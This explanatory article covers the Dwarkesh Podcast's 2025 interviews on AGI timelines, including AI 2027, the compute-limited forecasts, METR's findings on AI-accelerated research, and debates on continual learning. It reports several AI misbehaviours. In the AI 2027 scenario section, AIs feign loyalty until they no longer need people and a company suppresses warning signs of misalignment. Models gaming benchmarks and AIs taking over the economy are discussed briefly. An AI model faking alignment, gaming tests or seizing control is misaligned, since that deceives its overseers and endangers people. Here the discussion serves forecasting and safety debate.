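# The Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 and the dispute over how soon AGI will arrive

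## The podcast, its host and the terms of the dispute

The Dwarkesh Podcast is an interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, started it in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He first called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century British dinner club. In 2025 much of the show was about how soon AI will be able to do the intellectual work that people do. Guests gave dates from 2027 to 2045, and Patel, who also writes essays on the subject, has changed his own estimate twice.

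### How the show found its audience

In his August 2024 essay *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, Patel wrote that for two years he had been two months away from quitting the podcast. Around the time he left college, it had a few hundred listeners. One of them, Anil Varanasi, gave him $10,000 to work on it full time for six months, which Patel thought was a lot because he was living with his parents. By the time of the essay, he estimated the audience at hundreds of thousands, and advertising had become lucrative.

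View counts on individual videos are the best guide to the size of the podcast's audience in 2025. By June 2026, Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), an April interview with Meta's chief executive, had about 307,000 views on YouTube, and Patel's *Satya Nadella* (2025), a November interview with Microsoft's chief executive, had about 314,000. These figures exclude people who listened in a podcast app or read the transcript.

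These numbers are modest for YouTube, and the show's standing comes more from who listens. TIME, which put Patel on its 2024 list of the most influential people in AI, described the podcast as vital listening for people who work on the technology. In *Dwarkesh Patel*, an April 2025 episode of The Economist's podcast Money Talks, Bird and Wu presented him as Silicon Valley's favorite podcaster. Nadella called himself "a big listener" at the start of his first appearance, Patel's *Satya Nadella* of February 2025. The show's reach among policy people is harder to document, though its guests have included Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, and Dominic Cummings, who advised a later one.

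Preparation accounts for some of this. In his *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, Patel said that he spends one to two weeks preparing for each guest, reading their books and papers and talking to their colleagues. He chooses guests he wants to spend that time on, and turns down many famous people. His most popular guest by far is Sarah Paine, a naval historian whom few people outside her field had heard of. Patel also makes flashcards that a program quizzes him on for years afterwards, and he programs key ideas from scratch to check that he understands them. His interviews are therefore close to the level at which researchers talk among themselves, and anyone can search and quote the full transcripts. Being an outsider also helps him. Mercury, a financial company that publishes a magazine and has advertised on the podcast, quoted a disclaimer from one of his essays, which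 said that the people who could have written a better one hadn't done so because of confidentiality or because they had better uses for their time.

Patel argues with his guests and will take either side of the dispute. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, from April 2025, he spoke with the writers of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress, and told them that every step so far had been much harder than the strongest optimists expected. The same month he asked two forecasters who expected AGI much later how the work could take another thirty years after two years of such fast progress. TIME mentioned critics who find podcasts like his too friendly to technology executives. His tone is friendly, but he pressed Nadella three times in a row on why Microsoft was not spending far more than $80 billion if it believed AI could transform economic growth.

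### Sponsors, investments and friends

AI companies advertise on the show, and some of them employ its guests or sell to the companies that do. Google's Gemini sponsored the April 2025 episode with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu and the November episode with Ilya Sutskever. Patel wrote for the April episode that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model his team used most. Scale, which supplies training data to AI companies, sponsored the interview with Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer and the episode *Mark Zuckerberg*. Scale listed Google DeepMind and Meta as partners in its advertising copy. In August 2026, a product of Elon Musk's xAI sponsored the episode *Dylan Patel*.

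Patel has also invested in companies he covers. He put his own money into Mechanize, the startup that Erdil and Besiroglu founded to automate all work, as an angel investor, and disclosed this at the top of the notes to their episode. He made a similar disclosure about the chip startup MatX in his *Dwarkesh Podcast* notes of May 2026. In the March 2025 question-and-answer episode, he said he had immediately invested the advertising money from his first Zuckerberg interview in Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips. His two co-hosts on that episode, Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, were researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and he credited them and a few other friends with giving him the ideas behind the show.

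These interests do not all favor the same forecast. Nvidia and Mechanize both stand to gain if AI spreads quickly through the economy, yet Patel spent much of 2025 arguing that AGI was not close, and Mechanize's founders predicted a later arrival than anyone else in the series. If the ties have an effect, they more likely influence which guests Patel chooses and how hard he questions them. Nearly all the people in the table below build AI, used to build it, or forecast it for a living.

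### The interviews of 2025

Patel had been holding similar conversations for several years before 2025. Sutskever first came on the podcast in March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Zuckerberg in April 2024. Patel interviewed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI in 2027, in June 2024, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern that November. When Greenberg (2024), in *Human evolution and AI evolution*, asked what he had learned from the company leaders, Patel said that Sutskever and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seemed to believe that bigger versions of their current systems would reach AGI within a few years. Zuckerberg, as Patel understood him, did not expect a version of Meta's Llama 3 a hundred or even a thousand times larger to do so. A year later Sutskever returned for an episode with a title about the end of the age of scaling.

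Patel also turned the earlier interviews into a book, *The Scaling Era*, published digitally in March 2025. By then the new series had begun. The *Dwarkesh Podcast* feed lists episodes with Dean and Shazeer on 12 February and Nadella a week later.

| Date (2025) | Guest | Post at the time | Episode title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer | Google's chief scientist; co-lead of Gemini with Dean | 25 years at Google: from PageRank to AGI |
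| 19 February | Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander | Director of the AI Futures Project; author of the blog Astral Codex Ten | 2027 Intelligence Explosion: Month-by-Month Model |
| April | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | Co-founders of Mechanize, previously at the research group Epoch AI | AGI is Still 30 Years Away |
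| 29 April | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | AI will write most Meta code in 18 months |
| September | Richard Sutton | Professor of computer science, University of Alberta | Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end |
| 17 October | Andrej Karpathy | Founder of Eureka Labs, previously at OpenAI and Tesla | AGI is still a decade away |
| 12 November | Satya Nadella, with the chip analyst Dylan Patel as co-interviewer | Chief executive, Microsoft | How Microsoft is preparing for AGI |
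| 25 November | Ilya Sutskever | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence | We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research |

### How a language model learns

Patel rarely stops to explain basics. In the 2024 progress update, he called doing so for the audience "annoying and patronizing", so his guests assume listeners already know much of the technical background.

A language model's basic task is to predict the next word in a text. In Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean described an early version that Google built for translation in 2007, which stored how often every five-word sequence occurred in two trillion words of text. If "I really like this restaurant" occurred 17 times, "restaurant" was a plausible word to follow "I really like this". Such a table is limited because it has no entry for a sequence nobody has written before.

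Modern models replace the table with a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that word. If "restaurant" got 20%, the error is 1.61; if an adjustment raises that to 40%, the error drops to 0.92. Over trillions of words, the network can keep lowering its error only by learning grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because it is hard to predict the next line of a chemistry textbook without any chemistry. Shazeer told Patel that a system that predicted words really well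 could do almost anything, though several later guests disagreed.

The second method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Suppose a math problem has the answer 42. The model writes a hundred solutions, ten of which end in 42, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in those ten more likely and the steps in the other ninety less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, but some attempts must succeed, and there must be a reliable way to tell which ones did. Success is easy to check in mathematics and much harder to check in, say, managing an office. When a model fails at something, Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is to ask whether it was ever trained to do that thing.

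A lot then depends on generalization, which is how well what a model learns on some tasks carries over to different ones. Practicing on thousands of programming-contest problems may or may not make a model better at repairing a company's twenty-year-old payroll software.

Both stages require a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Forecasters count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude more compute means a thousand times more. Besiroglu told Patel that the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

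Once training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and serves copies of the same model to every user. If a user tells the model that their firm books train fares as client costs, it will do so for the rest of that conversation, because the instruction is part of the text it processes before each new word. A new conversation starts without the instruction. Many products save notes and insert them into later conversations, which works better for facts than for skills. Bricken said in March 2025 that a person who learns something new will try to form a summary that sticks, and that models did not get the opportunity; he called the tools for giving them a memory very primitive. Developers keep the weights frozen because a changed model needs testing again, training on one customer's documents could expose them to another customer, and learning a new task often damages old skills.

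With continual learning, a model would keep learning while in use. An assistant that filed expenses badly in January would file them well by June, because it would have learned from corrections and picked up unwritten office habits, much as a new employee does. Patel told Nadella in November 2025 that if copies of one model worked in every kind of job, the developer could merge what they had all learned back into that model. Each copy would then have the experience of all the others, which is impossible for human workers.

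### AGI, timelines and the intelligence explosion

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best human experts in every field. The guests did not all use the same test for AGI, which explains some of the difference between their predicted dates. Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu about a "drop-in remote worker", a system that could take over a job done entirely on a computer. Erdil gave a date for a system that could do literally everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu remarked that it matters whether one means everything or most things. Nadella rejected this kind of test. He dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was a world economy growing at 10% a year. A system could pass Erdil's test and still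 fail Nadella's for years if businesses were slow to reorganize around it.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2060. In conversation, people usually give only the median, which here is 2035. Two people who both say 2035 may still disagree sharply about the chance of AGI in the next three years.

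The shortest timelines mostly rest on an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Alexander and Kokotajlo track it with a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary research progress people make in one month with AI's help. Their scenario has a multiplier of about five early in 2027, for progress in methods as opposed to chips. At that rate, a year's worth of progress takes 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. If, for illustration, each year's worth of progress doubled the multiplier, the next would take 1.2 months and the one after that 0.6, and the total would never pass 4.8 months, however much progress was made. But if each year's worth of progress also took twice as much research as the one before, the two effects would cancel. Every step would take 2.4 months, and progress would be fast but steady, with no explosion. The argument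 therefore depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

Besiroglu objected to the concept of an intelligence explosion. He told Patel that the term was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Power did surge, but farming, transport, law, finance and the growth of cities also changed, and those changes may have mattered as much. By his own count, Patel changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times in the conversations leading up to the *AI 2027* interview.

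## AI 2027 and the case for 2045

On 3 April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* and Patel released his interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander. On 17 April, he released one with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought full automation of remote work was about two decades away. The two pairs disagreed mainly about what limits AI research. If the limit is a shortage of good researchers, AI that can do research will remove it, but smarter software alone will help much less if the limit is compute or the many other things a growing economy supplies.

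### From better coding to superintelligence

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the next five years of AI. He told Patel that he had deleted its last chapter, on 2027, because AI was starting to automate its own development by then and he found the result too confusing. *AI 2027* fills that gap. Its first two years are fairly quiet. AI companies work on agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and especially on coding agents. *AI 2027* focuses less on whether an agent can organize an office party than on whether it speeds up the people building the next agent.

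The scenario then reaches three milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which takes over the programming but still lacks judgement about which experiments to run. The team guessed that it would make algorithmic progress (better methods) five times faster. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does all of the research work and raises the speedup to about 25 times. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, for which Kokotajlo recalled a speedup in the hundreds, or perhaps 1,000 times.

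The team dated each milestone by estimating how long it would take to reach at the ordinary human pace and dividing by the multiplier at that point. At 25x, a year of algorithmic progress takes 14.6 days. A step that would take people ten years would take under five months, or less if the multiplier kept rising. Alexander suggested to Patel that the scenario could be seen as a forecast of superintelligence for 2070 or 2100, but with the last 50 to 70 years of progress all happening between 2027 and 2028.

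These multipliers apply only to algorithms. AI also improves because companies train it with more compute, which in the early stages keeps growing at its usual speed. Kokotajlo therefore put the overall speedup from a superhuman coder at about 2.5x. If an ordinary year brings three units of progress from algorithms and five from compute, the coder would raise the algorithms' share to fifteen and leave compute's at five. The total would rise from eight units to twenty, or 2.5 times as many. Kokotajlo did not derive his figure this way, and an even split between algorithms and compute would give 3x. With the three-to-five split, a 25x multiplier for algorithms gives 10x overall.

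Kokotajlo said he was not very confident in the 5x figure. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as the scenario describes, and defended it as a possibility people should prepare for.

### Ten Napoleons

Patel found the 5x plausible but doubted the step from there to 1,000x within about a year. Friends at the AI companies had told him that a core pretraining team of 20 to 30 people makes the important algorithmic discoveries. He argued that if a shortage of researchers were the problem, Google would move its smartest people from across the company onto that team and OpenAI would hire and train every Harvard math PhD, but neither was doing so. He added that although people used to say one Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons are not worth 400,000.

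Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He assumes in his model that adding researchers brings steeply diminishing returns, so the millionth copy of an AI adds very little. Faster thinking helps more, and the scenario's AIs think 20 times as fast as people and later about 90 times as fast. But extra speed also stops helping once something else runs short. Progress then depends on compute for experiments and what he called research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments and learn a lot from each one. If better taste lets a company learn as much from one experiment as it used to learn from ten, it can learn ten times as much with the same chips. The 25x depends heavily on how good the AIs' taste becomes, and Kokotajlo described the team's numbers as best guesses.

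Patel also suspected that AI researchers would run out of the right data. People learn from far fewer examples than models do, and a model might have to work in the real world to learn the way people do. Kokotajlo replied that an AI learning to do AI research gets its feedback inside the data center, from its own experiments. Patel pointed out that models already find ways to score well on benchmarks without doing what the benchmarks are meant to test. Kokotajlo said they could build new benchmarks, but granted that the process might go wrong without contact with the outside world.

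Patel and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long a million AIs would need to learn to work together. People needed most of their history to invent the joint-stock company, and Patel guessed that the AIs would need five years. Kokotajlo answered that five years at 50 times human speed is 250 years of experience, and that the AIs would start with everything people already know about running organizations. The scenario allows six to eight months, though he could imagine it taking two months or 18.

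They also differed by about a factor of ten on how long superintelligence would need to build a robot economy that could keep going without people. The scenario takes about a year from early 2028, while Patel guessed 2040. Alexander based his estimate on the Second World War, when the United States took about three years to convert car factories to make bombers. He thought superintelligence could do the equivalent three times faster.

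The robot economy matters to the scenario because of misalignment, when an AI has goals its developers did not intend. In mid-2027 the leading company finds worrying but inconclusive signs, such as lie detectors going off. In one ending the company goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning staff can follow, loses a couple of months and ends up with loyal AIs. In the other it makes the warning signs go away and carries on, and the AIs only pretend to be loyal until they no longer need people. Fear of losing to China pushes the company toward the second choice, and later leads both governments to put AI into factories and weapons quickly. Kokotajlo told Patel that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 70%. Alexander said 20%, not counting futures in which a small group of people seizes power.

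### The argument from compute

Besiroglu told Patel that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since 2012, and that AI had gained perhaps three big capabilities in that time, or roughly one for every three orders of magnitude. The first was playing complex games such as Go, followed by sophisticated language and then abstract reasoning with coding and math. He said AI still lacked, among other things, coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a human-like grasp of images, sound and other kinds of input.

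Three more capabilities at the old rate would need about nine more orders of magnitude. From limits on energy and chip production, Besiroglu and his colleagues calculated that only three or four remained before data centers, power plants and chip factories would take up a sizable share of world output. After that, compute could grow only about as fast as chips improve and the economy expands. This is why Erdil's date for AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does was around 2045, with Besiroglu about five years earlier. (The "30 years" in the episode's title overstates even Erdil's number.)

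The weak point of the argument is how it counts advances. Someone who regards acting independently as a small extension of reasoning will expect it to require far less compute. Patel made this objection, arguing that turning a pretrained model into ChatGPT took about 1% more compute and that teaching models to reason had also taken little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy to add only to people who already have a large pretrained model, and that it would have looked impossible in 2015. Independent action might look simple in hindsight too, after years of work on chips, data and training methods.

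Erdil thought that people who expect AGI soon oversimplify what jobs involve. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but even a travel agent spends little of the day booking flights. He also told Patel about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have given a stuck player decent advice about the cave.

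Patel's best evidence on the other side came from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. It had found that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every seven months. At that rate, tasks would grow from one hour to 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work, in less than five years. Erdil answered that METR had to choose compact tasks with clear scores, while real AI research involves vague instructions and enormous code bases. A person who did well on METR's tasks would probably also be a good researcher, but in AI those skills often don't go together.

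### Fast growth without an intelligence explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu rejected the intelligence explosion because they thought its proponents underestimated how hard it is to automate research and how much software progress depends on compute. Besiroglu said algorithms in traditional software had improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware. In AI, algorithmic progress sped up when companies began to scale up compute. New methods also tended to come from the labs with the most chips, and several of the most important ones, including the transformer design behind modern language models, were ways to use chips better.

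Patel was not convinced that compute had caused the progress, since OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less of it. He also cited Kokotajlo's survey of AI researchers, who said they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. Erdil replied that a researcher who loses compute still benefits from what everyone else discovers with theirs, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less. Besiroglu admitted that the data on both sides was poor. He also thought that if AGI arrived in 2027, an explosion driven by software alone would be quite likely, because there would have been too little compute to explain AGI any other way.

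Both men nevertheless expected AI to produce economic growth of more than 30% a year, three times what Nadella would accept as proof of AGI. Erdil gave Patel the standard estimates that a 1% increase in labor raises output by about 0.6%, and a 1% increase in capital, such as machines and buildings, raises it by about 0.3%. Doubling capital alone therefore multiplies output by 2^0.3, a 23% increase. Doubling both multiplies it by 2^0.9, an 87% increase. China grew at around 10% a year mostly by adding capital and adopting existing technology, without a huge increase in its workforce. AI would let an economy multiply its workers as well, and a larger economy would also do more research and collect more data. Erdil used the light bulb to show why invention is not enough. When Edison had one that worked, homes still had no electricity, so he had to build power plants and lines too.

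Patel introduced the pair as believing that the whole "alignment" framing is wrong. The same view of growth shaped what Erdil said about an AI takeover. Kokotajlo imagined a separate AI economy that could outgrow the human one and turn against it. Erdil thought this idea came from Kokotajlo's belief in a software explosion, and he expected AIs to work inside the existing economy, which already has suppliers and markets. He conceded that AIs would eventually run most of the economy and could probably take over if they all decided to. But he argued that the United States could easily invade Guatemala and doesn't, because it has little to gain. The comparison shows that being able to do something doesn't mean doing it, but it leaves open whether AIs would want the right things, which is the question alignment researchers are asking.

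Besiroglu said he would change his mind if a model could download a new game from Steam, the online game store, and finish it without having seen any guides. He said the same of OpenAI's revenue reaching $500 billion a year. He gave $100 billion a year about a 40% chance and said it would not change his view much.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

For a while events seemed to favor those who expected AGI later. *AI 2027* puts its 5x multiplier at about March 2027, but around the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code, was late 2029. By April his median was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*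 (2026) and adopted a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They track the speedup minus one, so if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the number is 0.5. Doubling that number once brings the speedup to 2x, and doubling it again brings the speedup to 3x.

The big change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers reviewed internal data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in compute did not explain it. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

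Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. By Lorica's account, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4x if models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that its internal models rule out this reading.

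METR's 2x compares the overall pace of improvement with Anthropic's own earlier pace, whatever the cause, while the multiplier in *AI 2027* counts only how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what an overall doubling implies if AI caused it. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress and compute grows as usual, algorithms must advance three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2x to 3x, which is comparable to the scenario's multiplier of 5x for early 2027 in a way that METR's 2x is not.

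Cotra then asked how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. If labor and experimental compute matter equally and compute is fixed, tripling algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra roughly estimated 10x. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI would beat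 top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The largest single reason for the change was METR's report on one company. They published in a hurry and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

Faster research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought the findings strongly supported an early date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately supported the idea that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling from extra labor disproves the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but compute could still become the limit somewhat later, a claim Davidson had always found more plausible. Erdil had raised the same issue with Patel in 2025, asking how many orders of magnitude more efficient software could become before a fixed stock of chips held it back.

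Kokotajlo and Erdil, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, discussed this on the podcast on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot more than he had thought. Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought even the lower estimate was high enough that the world needed a serious plan. They still disagreed about how well the good behavior of current AIs predicts the way much more powerful AIs will treat people.

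Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040. He told Patel he expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, which would meet the first of Besiroglu's two tests. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

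## Patel, Sutton and Karpathy on how models learn

Erdil and Besiroglu had listed several abilities that AI still lacked, but Patel thought one missing ability mattered more than the rest. In an essay published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website on 2 June 2025, he argued that models would not replace office workers soon because they don't get better with practice.

### Learning the saxophone from notes

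Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language model tools for producing the podcast. He wanted them to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post online and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so language models should be good at them. He rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might also start at that level, but would improve.

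Patel gave the example of a child learning the saxophone, who blows into it, listens and adjusts. If a teacher instead sent each student away at the first mistake and gave the next one written notes on what had gone wrong, nobody would learn to play Charlie Parker, however good the notes became. Patel thought users were in the same position as this teacher, because they could only rewrite the instructions for a model that started afresh each time.

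Patel thought the existing workarounds were far from adequate. Models improve within a session. After he had rejected a few bad paragraphs and shown the model his own version, its suggestions for the next one got better, but it lost that improvement when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into written summaries, but Patel found that it would then undo an improvement they had made together because the summary left out the reason for it. RL can teach a skill, but somebody has to build a practice environment and a way of scoring it. His human editors had become very good without either, by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. A smarter model might one day set itself practice problems after a general comment from him, but he thought this sounded really hard.

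His friends Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken disagreed with him. Bricken had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, yet he still paid a person to do it, because the person would learn his preferences.

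Douglas and Bricken also expected that by the end of 2026 people would be able to have an agent do their taxes unsupervised. Patel bet against this. He argued that training would be slow and expensive because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could score the attempt, and that nobody has computer-use data on the scale of the internet's text. He also argued that even simple-sounding ideas take a long time to get working. OpenAI needed two years after GPT-4 to release o1, its first reasoning model, although training on math and coding problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward.

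He then gave two dates on which he would bet at even odds. The first was 2028, for AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. The second was 2032, for AI that could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar job. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his taste, the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to build this, but seven years is a long time in AI, and GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

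For the same reason, he expected a huge jump in the value of AI once the problem was solved. Patel thought such an AI might become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms, because copies of one model could pool what they learned. He expected some warning, because companies would rush out a crude version first. He also thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply after 2030 because, like Besiroglu, he did not think the growth in training compute could last. Companies had been more than quadrupling the compute for their largest training runs every year, a thousandfold increase in five years.

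Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed. He expected the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* in early 2028, and thought it roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. But he gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because AI would be speeding up research, and an idea that seemed due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. In the scenario, the company first uses a clumsy version of continual learning, retraining its model on recent work every week and then every day.

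Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 but did not accept that people learn in a fundamentally different way from RL. He thought people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work, and they learn less from each attempt, which researchers call poor sample efficiency. Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve Patel's transcript problem, but that nobody had yet built an easy-to-use feature for it. If he was right, Patel's hundred hours showed the limits of the products on sale in 2025 but were much weaker evidence about AI in 2032.

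Greenblatt also thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as a person. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as much as a person from the same data and computation would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once.

### Sutton's objection to imitation

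Richard Sutton thought the whole approach was wrong. He invented many of the main methods of reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, but not what will happen if it acts. Patel pointed out that you can ask a model how a user will probably respond. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said that if the user did something else, the model would not be surprised, because nothing in it would change.

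Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model has a goal, which is to predict the next word. Sutton replied that this was not a real goal, since predicting words has no effect on them. He argued that without a goal, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

Patel answered that imitation gives RL a starting point. A network with random weights would never solve an Olympiad problem, so RL would have no successes to build on. A model trained on millions of solutions will sometimes solve one and can then learn from its own results. He asked why this would not work elsewhere, given that models had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system searching for a proof has a goal, but he thought mathematics was a special case because a computer can work out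 the consequences of an assumption by itself but has to learn the consequences of an action from the world.

Patel also wondered how anyone learns from a reward that comes once in ten years, as when a founder sells a startup. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, a method he helped develop. The system keeps an estimate of how likely it is to succeed and treats a change in the estimate as a reward. If taking a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from, say, 50% to 60%, the program reinforces that move without waiting for the end of the game. A founder who makes progress can learn the same way.

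Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that seal hunting in the Arctic involves too many steps for anyone to reason out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error.

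The discussion drew on *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay on how methods that use more computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Many researchers cite it in favor of bigger language models. Sutton thought these models would also be beaten, because they depend on human text. He said that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to people who aren't. When Patel mentioned that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, would beat its predecessor AlphaGo every time, Sutton replied that the improvement came from learning without human games.

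In a follow-up episode, Patel said he understood Sutton better but still disagreed. He described imitation as RL in which each episode is one token (a word or word fragment) long. He compared human text to fossil fuels, arguing that it might run out as they will, but that civilization was not wrong to burn them. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors much closer to what Sutton had in mind.

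Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said language models were roughly a quarter of intelligence and objected again that their weights never change once they are in use. He called it a big mistake to train them on synthetic data, which software generates. Javed argued that people still have to decide which synthetic data is any good. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, an expert would first have to work out what to simulate, whereas the drone could learn by flying. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion adjustable weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

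### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy was more sympathetic to language models. He told Patel that a zebra can run within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built a great deal into it. Nobody can rerun evolution, and he regarded pretraining as a crude but workable substitute. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, recorded in October 2025, he responded to talk of a "year of agents" by saying he thought it should be a decade. By an agent he meant something you would hire in place of an employee or intern. Current agents were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well, had trouble with anything other than text, and did not remember what you told them. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

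Fortune (2025) described the interview as a sobering assessment and quoted Karpathy calling the industry's output "slop". In a blog post that shares the episode's title, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) noted that much depended on the definition of an agent. He wrote that agents able to replace an employee were clearly not coming in 2025, but coding agents good at using tools had already arrived.

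Patel and Karpathy discussed why models seem cleverer about what they have just read than about what they learned in training. Patel had calculated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits for each training token. For each token in the current conversation, it holds about 320 kilobytes of working data, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago, and what it holds from the current conversation to working memory.

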